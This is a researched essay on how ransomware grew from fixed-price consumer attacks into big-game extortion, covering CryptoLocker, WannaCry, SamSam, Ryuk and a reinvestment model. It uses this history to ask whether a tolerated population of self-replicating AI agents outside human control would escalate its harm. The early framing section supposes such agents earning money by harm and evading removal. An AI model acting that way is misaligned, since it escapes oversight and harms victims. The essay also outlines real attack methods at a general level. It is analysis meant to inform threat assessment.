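# How ransomware grew from a consumer nuisance into infrastructure extortion, and whether a tolerated rogue AI population would escalate the same way

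## How ransomware earns money and what it means for a threat to grow by reinvestment

Ransomware is malicious software, or an intrusion, that criminals use to block a victim's access to its data or systems until the victim pays. The idea is twenty years older than Bitcoin. In 1989 Joseph Popp, an AIDS researcher, sent fellow researchers 20,000 floppy disks that supposedly held a questionnaire about the risk of infection. After a computer had started up 90 times, the program on the disk demanded between $189 and $378, payable to a post-office box in Panama. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Koven* (2022) gives this account. Koven was testifying to a United States Senate committee as head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

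Until about 2017, ransomware mostly locked one device at a time. Since then, gangs have stopped a fuel pipeline and disrupted hospitals. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) cites a Chainalysis estimate that victims paid $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023. One explanation for this growth is that gangs spent their early ransoms on better tools, specialist partners and ways into richer organisations, which brought in larger ransoms. If that is right, the same loop might work for anything that earns money by doing harm and that the authorities leave alone while it is small, possibly including AI agents running outside human control.

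### From break-in to payment

In most attacks, criminals first collect ways into many networks and then choose which ones are worth extorting, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. Some scan the internet for devices missing a security fix. Others try common passwords, send emails that trick the reader into opening a malicious file, or buy stolen logins, which typically cost under $100. Much of this trade passes through initial-access brokers, who break into networks and sell access to other criminals. Brokers check that a login works, identify the company behind it, look up the company's value in business records, and resell access to promising targets for thousands of dollars.

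The buyer is usually an affiliate, a partner who breaks into victims' networks using someone else's ransomware and keeps most of the ransom. Starting from one machine, affiliates collect more passwords, gain administrator rights, switch off antivirus software and spread through the network, often with the same tools that security testers use. This can take hours or months. Then they copy out sensitive files, delete whatever backups they can find and encrypt the rest.

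*Ransomware*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how the encryption usually works. The program scrambles each file with a symmetric key, which both locks and unlocks it. This method is fast, which helps the attackers avoid detection. On the victim's machine, the program then generates a public key, which can only lock, and a private key, which unlocks what the public key has locked. It locks the file keys with this public key, then locks the private key with a second public key that belongs to the attackers. Everything needed to recover the files may now be on the victim's disk except the attackers' private key, which the victim pays the ransom to get.

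A victim with good backups can refuse to pay for decryption. This led gangs to adopt double extortion, in which they demand money both to restore systems and to keep stolen data unpublished. Some gangs skip encryption when the victims, such as law firms and healthcare providers, care more about keeping their data private than about losing their computers for a few days.

A victim considering payment often hires a professional negotiator, who haggles with the attackers over a chat site, buys the cryptocurrency (usually bitcoin) and sends it to an address they supply. The affiliate then shares the money with the operator, the core team that builds the ransomware and runs the payment site and the site for leaking stolen data. This arrangement is called ransomware-as-a-service. Accounts of the split vary widely. Koven puts the affiliate's share anywhere from 30% to 90%, *Ransomware* puts it at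 about 70%, and the NCSC and NCA say the operator took roughly 45% until competition between operators pushed that share down. Cable and colleagues, who traced the splits in Bitcoin's public ledger, found that each ransomware family had its own rate and that affiliates tended to keep a larger percentage of larger ransoms. This looks like bargaining power, since an affiliate who can deliver a big victim can take the business to another operator.

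The gang then launders its coins through mixers, services that pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide who owns what, and through exchanges that make few checks on their customers. By Koven's count, about half of the funds leaving ransomware addresses since 2020 had ended up at just six cryptocurrency businesses. Once the money is laundered, the gang spends it on wages, property, gold or the next attack.

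Commodity ransomware, which is older, needs little of this apparatus. It spreads widely, usually infects one device at a time and demands a fixed ransom, and its author often distributes it too. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) divided 13,497 ransom payments between commodity ransomware and ransomware-as-a-service. In its data, the 16 ransomware-as-a-service groups took $95.7 million and the 71 commodity groups took $5.5 million. The data depend on which payment addresses became public, and some groups are probably over-represented, according to the paper. The seventeenfold ratio is therefore rough, but the gap is probably too large for uneven reporting to explain.

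### Growth, escalation and toleration

A gang can double its income through growth, by making twice as many attacks of the same kind, or through escalation, by moving to more damaging targets or methods. The best-known form of escalation in ransomware is big-game hunting, which means choosing large organisations as victims because they can pay large ransoms.

Koven's figures show both going on at once. The average ransom payment was $25,000 in 2019, $88,000 in 2020 and over $121,000 in 2021. The median, the payment in the middle when all of them stand in order of size, went from about $2,500 to $4,000 to $6,000. So the top of the market moved a long way up while a large trade in small victims carried on underneath. (Payment size is only a stand-in for damage. A hospital can suffer badly and pay nothing.)

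More money need not lead to escalation. In SC Media's *After a lucrative year, what will ransomware groups do with newfound capital?*, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says that gangs had traditionally spent their profits on repeating the same basic cycle of attacks more often. The article also gives a reason not to escalate, since a gang that interrupts a country's fuel supply provokes that country's government. A sensible gang might therefore prefer to attack more medium-sized victims.

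A threat is endemic when it persists at some level because people suppress it without eliminating it. Ransomware is endemic in this sense. Koven counted at least 140 strains active in 2021, with an average life of just over two months, and many were run by the same gangs under new names. A threat is tolerated when those who could remove it leave it alone because removal looks too burdensome, the harm looks too small, or a state declines to act. The National Crime Agency believes that where Russian-language gangs have known links to the Russian state, those links in most instances go no further than "tolerance of their activities". A threat can be endemic without being tolerated, since the police may be trying hard to eliminate it and failing.

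A rogue AI population here means a set of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) that no person or organisation controls and that keep themselves running and make copies of themselves. Suppose one appeared, did minor harm and earned a little money. Governments might reasonably decide that hunting down every copy was not worth the expense. Whether the population remained a minor threat would then depend partly on what its earnings could buy. Ransomware can help answer that question because its payment record is long and partly public.

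### The reinvestment claim

The claim is that ransom income paid for the capabilities that let gangs reach larger victims. This goes well beyond the widely accepted point that gangs spend money on their business. Brammer (2022), in *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem*, divides the attack and payment process into six phases, ending with "resourcing", when gangs spend funds on new malware, personnel and tools. Smith (2025), in *Hit 'Em Where it Hurts*, describes that phase as what makes the process a cycle and gives examples of the purchases, such as "bulletproof" hosting, which is server space from owners who knowingly ignore crime. Both wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, and neither measured how much money was reinvested.

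Koven tried to measure this reinvestment. In 2021, 16% of the funds that ransomware operators sent out went to tools and services, up from 6% in 2020. She believes the extra spending is one reason ransom payments grew, but concedes that some of it may have been laundering. The causation could also run the other way, because a gang that has just collected a large ransom has more to spend. The evidence for one gang, Black Basta, is more direct. The security company Rapid7 (2025) reads the gang's leaked chats as confirmation that ransomware groups use ransoms to buy zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

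Attacks are cheap, which is a problem for the claim that ransomware grew by reinvestment. Oosthoek and colleagues write that ransomware-as-a-service allows attacks at near zero cost, and Meyers called them fairly low-cost operations. The NCSC and NCA mention a seller who offered the source code of the Dharma ransomware for as little as $2,000, and they see little need for criminals to develop zero-days while so many businesses leave known vulnerabilities unfixed. "Near zero" is the affiliate's cost, and somebody had to fund the operator's software and payment site. But if a few thousand dollars buys a way into a large company, a gang hardly needs large reserves. The claim therefore depends on whether a gang with no earlier ransom income could have reached the same victims.

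### A simple model

Let Y be a gang's income in a year:

Y = attacks × payment rate × average payment

The payment rate is the share of victims who pay. Let K be the gang's capital, meaning its cash plus everything it has bought that helps it earn more, such as software, servers and access to networks. Then

next year's capital = (1 − d)K + sY

where d is the share of capital that the gang loses to arrests, seizures and theft, and s is the share of income that it reinvests.

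In an invented example, a gang has capital K = $10 million and earns Y = $30 million a year. It reinvests a share s = 0.3 of its income and loses a share d = 0.5 of its capital. It keeps $5 million of its old capital, adds $9 million, and starts the next year with $14 million. If the payment rate halves and nothing else changes, income drops to $15 million, the gang adds only $4.5 million, and its capital shrinks to $9.5 million.

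The gang grows whenever the income it reinvests (sY) is greater than the capital it loses (dK). With the original income of $30 million, the police would have to destroy more than 90% of its capital in a year to make it shrink. If they destroyed only half, a 45% fall in the payment rate would also make it shrink. If income rises and falls in proportion to capital, these changes compound, so the gang with the original payment rate grows by 40% a year and the gang with the halved rate shrinks by 5% a year. Toleration lowers d. If the gang with the halved payment rate lost only a tenth of its capital each year instead of half, it would finish the year with $13.5 million, so it would grow despite the lower payment rate.

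Real values for these variables are hard to find. The nearest published figure to s is Koven's 16%, which covers tools and services but not wages. Even estimates of Y are revised later. Chainalysis first estimated 2020 ransoms at about $350 million, then at $694 million, and Cable and colleagues cite a later figure of $905 million.

When one part of Y changes, the others change too. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis data showing that the payment rate fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. Total income fell by only 8%, because claimed attacks rose by half and the victims who did pay paid more. The example of the invented gang did not include such offsetting changes.

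So far the model describes only growth. Growth becomes escalation if larger targets return more per dollar spent, where the return is the payment rate times the average payment, divided by the cost of an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small victim costs $1,000 to attack and one in ten pays $20,000, a return of $2 per dollar. A large victim costs $100,000 to attack and one in five pays $2 million, a return of $4 per dollar. A gang with only $5,000 would prefer the large victim but can't afford the attack, and earlier ransoms are one way to cover the difference. If the large attack cost only $5,000, the gang would already have enough money and would need only the idea of attacking large companies. Larger targets may also raise d, as they did for the gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

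The less it costs to reach a large victim, the less of the escalation reinvestment can explain. The rival explanations are that cryptocurrency made large payments practical, that tolerant states kept gangs safe, that criminals copied one another's methods and leaked tools, or that big organisations were badly defended all along.

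## CryptoLocker, Locky and WannaCry: fixed-price ransomware against individual computers

Joseph Popp's AIDS disk of 1989 probably earned him very little. The program scrambled the names of a victim's files but not their contents, and it used a symmetric key that anyone who took the program apart could find. By January 1990, Virus Bulletin (1990) had published a technical analysis of the disk by Jim Bates, and a program called CLEARAID could restore the names without Popp's help.

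The payment method was just as weak. Victims had to post money to Panama and wait for an answer, and Popp had to pay for the disks and postage before he received any money. TechTarget's *The history and evolution of ransomware* cites the postage as one reason to think he made little. On 18 January 1990, London police applied for a warrant to arrest him for blackmail, Virus Bulletin reported.

### What public-key encryption and Bitcoin solved

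Two researchers at Columbia University, Young and Yung, solved the encryption problem in 1996. They recall in *Cryptovirology*, published in Communications of the ACM, that they put only the attacker's public key in the program, so an antivirus analyst who took it apart would find nothing that could unlock the files. Each infected machine would also generate its own random file key, so a victim who paid would have no key that worked for other victims. Their conference paper also proposed that the attacker demand electronic money.

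The design was therefore public 17 years before CryptoLocker, but criminals took a long time to get it right. GPCode, which TechTarget dates to 2004, demanded as little as $20 and used home-made encryption that was easy to crack. Archievus (2006) had strong encryption but used the same password for every victim. Even in 2014, a program called CryptoDefense left a copy of the keys on the victim's computer. That mistake saved victims at least $175,000, according to *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (Conti, Gangwal and Ruj, 2018).

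Bitcoin, which started in 2009, solved the payment problem by letting victims in any country pay within minutes, and no bank could reverse the payment. But most CryptoLocker victims paid with MoneyPak, a prepaid cash voucher, according to Fox-IT's *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014). Vouchers were good enough for a $300 ransom but would have been unworkable for $1 million, so Bitcoin probably mattered more to the later growth of ransomware than to its first success.

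### CryptoLocker's business

CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013. Its operators first emailed it to business people, disguised as a customer's complaint. In October they switched to distributing it through Gameover Zeus, a botnet (a network of infected computers under criminals' remote control) already used to steal from bank accounts. Dell SecureWorks' *CryptoLocker Ransomware* describes how a second botnet, Cutwail, sent spam with a small program attached. If the recipient opened it, the program installed Gameover Zeus, which then installed CryptoLocker.

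Dell SecureWorks calls this a typical pay-per-installation arrangement, in which the botnet's owners charge for each computer on which they install someone else's program. CryptoLocker's ransoms can't have paid to build the botnet, because the botnet came first. But a newcomer could start with a small order and reinvest the first ransoms in the next one.

Fox-IT counted over 155,000 infected systems in October 2013 and about 50,000 a month afterwards. October made up nearly 29% of all infections up to May 2014, which implies a total of more than 530,000. A bulletproof host and a hidden service on Tor, a network that conceals a server's location, kept the payment system running when security researchers disrupted parts of it.

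CryptoLocker's ransom was $300 or 2 bitcoins, due within 72 hours. When the price of Bitcoin rose sharply in late 2013, the operators cut the ransom to 1 bitcoin, then 0.5, then 0.3. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CryptoLocker's Ransom Haul Potentially Close to $1 Million in 100 Days*, the Dell SecureWorks researcher Keith Jarvis estimates that at least 0.4% of victims paid, and very likely many times that. If 0.4% of 530,000 victims paid $300 each, the operators earned about $640,000, and if 2% did, about $3.2 million.

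Victims who missed the deadline could still buy their files back for 10 bitcoins, later reduced to 2. Conti and colleagues identified 804 ransom payments in Bitcoin, worth about $449,000 at the time. Only 123 were late payments, but they brought in $214,000, nearly half the total. The operators had set one low price for everyone and then discovered, perhaps by accident, that some victims would pay several times as much.

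Jarvis said in SC Magazine's *CryptoWall surpasses CryptoLocker in infection rates* that CryptoLocker's operators could have infected millions of machines at any time and "made the decision not to". He was judging from outside the gang, and the reason for their restraint is unclear. If he is right, CryptoLocker did not stay small for lack of money.

In June 2014 an international police operation took down Gameover Zeus and, with it, CryptoLocker. Investigators also obtained CryptoLocker's database of private keys, so victims could be offered a free recovery tool. Public-key encryption had kept anyone from recovering files by studying the program, but it depended on the operators keeping the private keys on their server secret.

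The takedown did little to stop the trade. CryptoWall, which copied CryptoLocker's appearance and behaviour, had been circulating since November 2013 and had used the Cutwail spam botnet since March 2014. By August its victims had paid at least $1 million, according to The Register's *KER-CHING! CryptoWall ransomware scam rakes in $1 MEEELLION* (2014). Dark Reading's *CryptoWall More Pervasive, Less Profitable Than CryptoLocker* describes it as technically cruder and less profitable than CryptoLocker, although it had infected more systems. Dell SecureWorks' *CryptoWall Ransomware* also reports that a growing number of other file-destroying families followed CryptoLocker. These imitators did not need to match CryptoLocker's profits, since they had seen that the method worked and could hire some of the same suppliers.

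### Counting the ransoms

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so researchers can add up ransom payments if they know which addresses belong to the gangs. Researchers tried this in two 2018 studies.

*Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) starts with about 7,000 addresses reported by victims and security researchers. It expands the list by clustering addresses that fund the same transaction, since one person probably holds the keys to all of them. If A and B pay together, and later B and C pay together, all three probably have the same owner. The paper then discards addresses that were active before their ransomware family first appeared, a date taken mainly from Google searches. It also removes "collector" addresses, where a gang pools its ransoms, to avoid counting the same money twice. It finds at least $12.8 million in ransom payments across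 35 families between 2013 and mid-2017.

More than 60% of this, $7.8 million, went to Locky, which appeared in early 2016. Oosthoek and colleagues counted only $5.5 million for all 71 commodity groups, and their data include Locky's addresses, so they must have classed Locky as ransomware-as-a-service. Its pricing still looks like that of the older trade, since its addresses received about $1,150 each on average.

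Conti and colleagues covered 20 families and used a stricter test. They too clustered addresses, and they added those that seemed to receive the change from a gang's transactions. But they counted a payment as a ransom only if it matched a sum the gang was demanding on that date, allowing for transaction fees and the day's movements in the price of Bitcoin. They also reported the total received by the addresses, which for two families was far larger than the ransom total.

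| Family | Paquet-Clouston and colleagues: minimum payments | Conti and colleagues: payments matching a demand | Conti and colleagues: everything received |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLocker | $519,991 | $449,275 | $42.3 million |
| CryptoWall | not among the 15 largest | $2.2 million | $45.4 million |
| Locky | $7.8 million | not covered | not covered |
| WannaCry | $102,703 | $86,077 | $99,549 |
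| NotPetya | $11,458 | $9,836 | $10,284 |

The totals above $40 million are therefore not estimates of ransom income. For CryptoWall, Conti and colleagues found another 715 payments between $1,500 and $10,000 that were probably also ransoms. Including them would raise its income to about $4.5 million.

Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, recalculated CryptoLocker's total with 15 combinations of methods to find out how it could go so wrong. Clustering from the same two starting addresses as Paquet-Clouston and colleagues gave between $305,000 and $528,000. Conti and colleagues had started from four addresses. One of the extra two was a customer's wallet at BTC-e, an exchange that held the keys to all its customers' wallets, so clustering treated every customer as the same person. The other fell into a huge false cluster. With no filters,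 the four addresses grew to 12.8 million, and CryptoLocker appeared to have earned $26 billion. When Gomez and colleagues did not expand the two suspect addresses into clusters and counted only payments of the right size and date, the total was $313,000.

They doubt that the two extra addresses belonged to CryptoLocker, though they can't prove it. If they are right, most of the $42.3 million probably wasn't ransom money. The record for Razy, a small ransomware family, contained an even simpler mistake. Its only listed address was one the FBI had used to hold bitcoins seized from the drug market Silk Road.

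The lower bounds can also fall far below the true total, because a researcher who starts with too few addresses may miss whole clusters. Another study of CryptoLocker found an extra address that led to 3,489 more, which raised its total to about $2 million according to Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, or $667,000 according to Gomez and colleagues. Gomez and colleagues measured the shortfall using DeadBolt, a 2022 ransomware whose operators published each decryption key on the Bitcoin ledger when a victim paid. This let them find nearly every payment. The payments came to $2.47 million, 39 times what they would have estimated from the addresses that internet scans turned up. None of these studies includes CryptoLocker's MoneyPak income.

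So $12.8 million is a minimum, and the true figure could easily be several times larger. Some popular figures still look implausibly high. TechTarget repeats a claim that CryptoLocker took $27 million in its first two months, which would require 90,000 victims paying $300 each. *CryptoLocker Ransomware Likely Grabbed Millions of Dollars* (Lemos, 2013) reports at least 200,000 infected computers in the first 100 days, so unless that count is far too low, almost half the victims would have had to pay.

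### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening an email. It spread through a flaw in Windows using EternalBlue, an attack tool that had leaked from the United States National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak, but many people had not installed it. The worm reached more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

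WannaCry demanded $300, or $600 after three days. Conti and colleagues found 341 payments worth just under $100,000, of which 238 matched those demands. This is less than 50 cents per infected computer, and fewer than one victim in 500 paid. The failure was partly due to a bug. WannaCry should have given each victim a separate Bitcoin address, but it showed everyone one of the same three, which made it hard to tell who had paid. Its spread also ended early because the researcher Marcus Hutchins discovered a "kill switch". Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer.

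NotPetya followed in June 2017, hidden in an update to accounting software common in Ukraine. It also used EternalBlue, along with passwords collected from infected machines. Its ransom was $300, but it damaged disks irreversibly, and many researchers concluded that money was not the main aim. It received 70 payments, worth about $10,000 in total.

Both attacks did far more damage than their income would suggest, and much of that damage was due to a leaked tool. Neither relied on saved ransom money to spread as far as it did. A population of attackers with almost no earnings could have done the same with that tool, which is a problem for any policy that judges a threat by how much money it makes.

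### What the early money could have bought

Most ransomware gangs made very little money. Of the 35 families that Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied, 28 each took in less than $100,000 in payments the researchers could identify. That might cover servers, some spam and a modest living for one or two people. The three largest families took almost nine-tenths of the total.

A shortage of cash probably doesn't explain why the gangs behind CryptoLocker and Locky kept charging individuals a few hundred dollars. Brokers later charged thousands of dollars for access to a promising company's network. At $5,000 each, CryptoLocker's identified Bitcoin income would have bought access to about a hundred such networks, and Locky's to more than 1,500. These are later prices, though, and there may have been much less access for sale in 2013.

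How the operators spent the ransoms is mostly unknown. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced the coins to 2,077 addresses where ransoms accumulated, but could identify the owners of only 163. Of those, 86 belonged to exchanges, 47 to gambling sites and 12 to mixers. Once coins reach an exchange, the public ledger doesn't show whether their owner spent them on programmers or a car.

Better software is the purchase that outsiders can see most easily. CryptoWall's developers released three new versions between November 2014 and November 2015, with faster encryption and a separate payment address for each victim. But such improvements seem to have been cheap. Another ransomware family, DMA Locker, went through four versions in under five months, and no ransom income funded the first. DMA Locker's identified ransoms totaled between $178,000 and $1.8 million, depending on the study.

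The most useful thing these gangs gained may have been information. CryptoWall's probable ransoms include 131 payments of about $10,000, which make up 3% of the payments and 29% of the money. Conti and colleagues never saw a demand for that sum, but inferred from the timing and number of these payments that they were ransoms. A gang could find this pattern in its own accounts without reinvesting anything, and one that noticed it had good reason to look for richer victims.

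## SamSam and Ryuk: the move from home computers to whole organisations

Fixed-price ransomware spread automatically, so its operators rarely knew whether they had locked a student's laptop or a hospital's server. From 2016 a few gangs instead broke into an organisation's network by hand, explored it, and then locked as many of its computers as they could at the same time.

An attacker inside a network can find out how much money the victim has, which computers it can't work without and where it keeps its backups. All of this affects the ransom, because a sensible victim will pay no more than it can afford and no more than it would lose by refusing. An attacker can raise both limits by picking a rich victim and locking every computer and backup.

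CrowdStrike's *Timelining GRIM SPIDER's Big Game Hunting Tactics* describes this approach, known as big-game hunting, as low-volume, high-return crime in which attackers deploy the ransomware days to months after breaking in. During that time the attackers have to do skilled work, and the victim has a chance to notice them.

### SamSam

SamSam was arguably the first ransomware to popularise the method, according to *A Nasty Trick* (Goody, Kennelly and colleagues, 2019), an analysis from the security company FireEye. In November 2018 a grand jury in New Jersey charged two men in Iran, Faramarz Shahi Savandi and Mohammad Mehdi Shah Mansouri, with writing and using it. The indictment, *United States v. Savandi and Mansouri* (2018), alleges that they attacked more than 200 victims, collected over $6 million in ransoms and caused over $30 million in further losses. The U.S. Department of Justice's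 *Two Iranian Men Indicted for Deploying Ransomware to Extort Hospitals* names some of the victims, including the cities of Atlanta and Newark, the Port of San Diego, the University of Calgary and six healthcare organisations.

*SamSam*, a July 2018 paper by the security company Sophos, explains how the attacks worked. At first the attackers got in through known flaws in JBoss, a common server program. Later they mostly guessed weak passwords for Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people control a computer from elsewhere. Once inside, they ran Mimikatz, a free password-stealing program, and waited, sometimes for days, for an administrator to log in. With the administrator's password they could scan the network, make a list of computers and copy SamSam onto all of them using PsExec, a legitimate Windows administration tool.

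The SamSam attackers usually started the encryption late at night. If antivirus software stopped it, they tried again with a newer version from a stockpile. SamSam also encrypted the files that programs need to run, so victims with copies of their documents still had to reinstall the software on each computer.

SamSam infected about 3,789 computers in Atlanta in March 2018. At an hour each, reinstalling them would take one person almost two years of full-time work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta U.S. Attorney Charges Iranian nationals for City Of Atlanta ransomware attack*, the ransom was 0.8 bitcoin per computer or 6 bitcoins for all of them, so a victim that needed eight computers back would pay less by choosing the full set. The city did not pay, and the page that supposedly held the key went offline within days. The attack cost the city millions of dollars. The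 Atlanta Journal-Constitution questioned whether somebody had paid, because the New Jersey indictment says Savandi received ransom proceeds soon after the attack, but the city denied that even its insurer had paid.

Sophos traced $5.9 million in SamSam ransoms, while the highest earlier estimate was $850,000. About 233 victims had paid an average of roughly $25,000 each, more than twenty times the average for a Locky address. The share of victims who paid is very uncertain. Sophos estimated it at one in four, but based this on a guess that SamSam attacked one new victim a day. Prosecutors counted "more than 200" victims, which would be fewer than the payers Sophos found, so they presumably included only victims they could identify.

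SamSam's prices were high for the time, but crude. According to the ransom note reproduced in the indictment, the attackers who hit Newark in April 2017 wanted 1.7 bitcoins for one computer or 24 for all of them. A victim could also pay 12 bitcoins for half the keys, check that they worked, and then buy the rest. These options let victims with greater needs choose to pay more, but there is little sign that the attackers adjusted their prices much to the victim's wealth. The largest ransom Sophos found was $64,000, and a city of over 480,000 people could surely have afforded more than 6 bitcoins.

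### Ryuk and the machines TrickBot had already infected

Ryuk appeared in August 2018. CrowdStrike's *Big Game Hunting with Ryuk* attributes it to Wizard Spider, CrowdStrike's name for a Russia-based gang that had previously focused on wire fraud. The gang committed that fraud using TrickBot, a program that steals people's banking passwords.

The first stage of a Ryuk attack could be as indiscriminate as CryptoLocker's. In one case Goody and colleagues investigated, the attackers sent organisations in many industries a spreadsheet that supposedly contained a payroll schedule. If the recipient opened the spreadsheet and let it run its built-in commands, it installed TrickBot, which could then spread to other computers on the same network. Wizard Spider also paid or persuaded the gang behind another botnet, Emotet, to distribute TrickBot.

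The attackers could choose among their victims after infecting them. Goody and colleagues explain that criminals can profile infected networks and work out how to make the most money from each. If ransomware looked like the best option, an attacker took over manually, much as SamSam's attackers did, and copied Ryuk to sometimes hundreds of machines.

Other criminals had done something similar. Outpost24's *A brief history of ransomware* describes how a gang called Anunak installed software that stole card details on selected computers already infected with Dridex, another banking program. Evil Corp, the gang behind Dridex, then used its infections to install BitPaymer, ransomware aimed at large organisations. CrowdStrike found that one of Ryuk's ransom notes looked remarkably like BitPaymer's, but couldn't tell whether Wizard Spider had copied it or the two gangs were sharing information.

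Ryuk's encryption also suited whole organisations. Ryuk's developers adapted it from Hermes, a commodity ransomware that generated a new pair of keys on the victim's machine. They built a separate copy of Ryuk for each victim, with the keys already inside, so that one decryption key could unlock every computer in the organisation but would not help any other victim if it leaked.

At first it was unclear whether a single gang did all this. Goody and colleagues thought that a TrickBot customer might be selling access to someone else. By June 2019 CrowdStrike had high confidence that Ryuk belonged to Wizard Spider's core group. But *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), a study of the gang's finances, found that 17 of 41 known Ryuk payment addresses split the ransom by an exact percentage, most often 35%, which suggests that outside partners got a share of some ransoms.

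By January 2019 Ryuk had received 705.8 bitcoins in 52 payments, then worth $3.7 million. Gray and colleagues later identified another $26.5 million in likely ransoms from before March 2020, when the gang paused Ryuk and a successor, Conti, emerged. They looked for payments that came almost entirely from reputable exchanges or one suspected broker, were split by a round percentage, and led to addresses in the gang's leaked chats. MITRE's *Wizard Spider* cites a higher FBI figure of $61 million in under a year.

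### Pricing by ability to pay

The Ryuk payments that CrowdStrike saw ranged from 1.7 to 99 bitcoins, or about $9,000 to $520,000 at the exchange rate it used. CrowdStrike infers that the gang set each ransom according to the victim's size and value. Haggling and payment by instalments could explain some of this nearly sixtyfold spread, but probably not all of it.

A gang can earn more by charging each victim according to what it would pay, which economists call price discrimination. Suppose a gang has locked ten small companies that would each pay up to $50,000 and one large company that would pay up to $1 million. If the gang charges everyone $50,000, it earns $550,000. If it charges everyone $1 million, only the large company pays, and the gang earns $1 million. If it charges each company its maximum, it earns $1.5 million. To do this, the gang needs to know roughly what each victim can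 afford, and once inside a victim's network it can read the accounts. Oosthoek and colleagues note that attackers sometimes use a victim's own financial documents to justify a higher price.

A second invented example compares attacks on 1,000 home users and one company. Suppose labour costs $50 an hour and infecting the home users takes 10 hours because the process is mostly automatic. Attacking the company takes three people four weeks, or 480 hours.

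| | 1,000 home users | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom per victim | $300 | $1 million |
| Payment rate | 1% | 25% |
| Expected income | $3,000 | $250,000 |
| Labour cost | $500 | $24,000 |
| Expected profit | $2,500 | $226,000 |

The payment rates are not absurd. Gomez and colleagues estimated that 0.7% of DeadBolt infections led to a payment, and Sophos estimated 25% for SamSam. A $1 million ransom would have been very high for SamSam or early Ryuk, but it is closer to what large victims pay now. The median payment in Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* is $769,000, down from $1 million a year earlier.

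The company's expected profit is about 90 times as large, but it takes 48 times as much work. In the same 480 hours, the gang could infect 48,000 home users and expect a profit of $120,000, so the company is the better target by less than a factor of two. If the company's chance of paying fell below 14.4%, the home users would be the better target, assuming the gang could find 48,000 of them. The example ignores what a botnet operator would charge to infect home computers and what a broker would charge for access to the company.

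Risk is a bigger problem for a poor gang. Three times out of four, it does a month's work on a company and earns nothing. It has a 24% chance of failing five times in a row, which would mean spending $120,000 on labour with no income. A gang can survive this if it has savings, another source of income or members willing to work unpaid. This may be the best argument that capital mattered to big-game hunting, even though the software and passwords were cheap.

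SamSam's attackers could avoid most of this risk by choosing more victims and charging each one less. If they did attack one organisation a day and one in four paid, a month without a ransom would be extremely unlikely.

### Where the starting capital came from

SamSam seems to have needed very little money. The tools Sophos found were all publicly available and mostly free. Sophos didn't know how the attackers found their victims. The attackers may have bought lists of vulnerable servers or used public search engines that index internet-connected devices.

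The dates in the indictment leave little time for reinvestment. The two men allegedly finished the first working version of SamSam in December 2015 and attacked a business in Mercer County, New Jersey, on 11 January 2016. They attacked Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center, a Los Angeles hospital, on 5 February, and MedStar Health, which ran ten hospitals, on 27 March. The first purchase listed in the indictment is a rented server in Europe on 15 May, though they may have made earlier purchases that it doesn't list. They went from a local business to a hospital in 25 days, and nothing in the indictment or Sophos' report suggests that they had run a consumer ransomware operation before.

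It is less clear how they used the later ransoms. In February 2016 they agreed to split the proceeds equally, and from July they had an exchanger convert bitcoins into Iranian rials and deposit the money in their accounts. They released improved versions of SamSam in June and October 2017. By 2018 they sometimes encrypted a network within hours of breaking in, which had once taken them weeks, and they demanded larger ransoms. Practice could explain these improvements as well as money could. Prosecutors charged only two men, and Sophos had thought there was probably only one, so they don't appear to have spent much of their $6 million on staff. In the earlier model, their reinvestment rate *s* may have been close to zero.

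Wizard Spider had far more capital, but much of it came from bank fraud. TrickBot, which researchers first identified in 2016, evolved from a banking program called Dyre, whose operators were based in Moscow, according to *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Additional Members of the Russia-Based Trickbot* (2023). Dyre had gone offline in 2015, according to the Center for Internet Security's *TrickBot*. Kovalev, a member of the group, faces American charges over break-ins to bank accounts as early as 2009 and 2010, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang* (2023). The same announcement says another member worked on money-laundering and fraud projects. By 2018, then, the group had programmers, launderers, a supply of spam and many infected networks.

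Adding ransomware to all this was probably cheap. Hermes had sold on criminal forums for $300. That price bought a finished program, perhaps without the source code that Ryuk's developers would have needed, but it suggests that the software was a small part of the cost. Access to rich victims was the expensive part, and TrickBot already provided it.

Ryuk therefore supports a broader version of the reinvestment claim, in which the proceeds of one crime fund the tools for a more damaging one. It doesn't show that consumer ransoms paid for attacks on organisations, and nobody has published accounts showing how much of the bank-fraud money went into TrickBot. CryptoLocker had also depended on a bank-fraud botnet, so ransomware gangs relied on bank-fraud tools at both stages.

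Imitation probably mattered too. When Ryuk appeared, SamSam had been extorting hospitals for over two years, and its attacks had been publicly reported. Wizard Spider seems to have followed the news. It stopped putting Bitcoin addresses in its ransom notes on 29 November 2018, a day after American prosecutors unsealed the charges against Savandi and Mansouri.

In at least one case, TrickBot may have been on a victim's network for a year before Ryuk arrived. Ryuk was only a few months old when Goody and colleagues reported this, so the attackers had probably been making money from their access in some other way. An organisation that found TrickBot during that year and treated it as a minor bank-fraud problem would have left the attackers with the access they needed to shut down its network.

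## REvil, affiliates and the market for network access

Wizard Spider already had a supply of infected companies when it took up ransomware. Most criminals did not, and many who could break into a company couldn't write reliable ransomware. Ransomware-as-a-service let criminals divide the work. One of the best-known services was REvil, also called Sodinokibi, which probably grew out of an earlier service called GandCrab.

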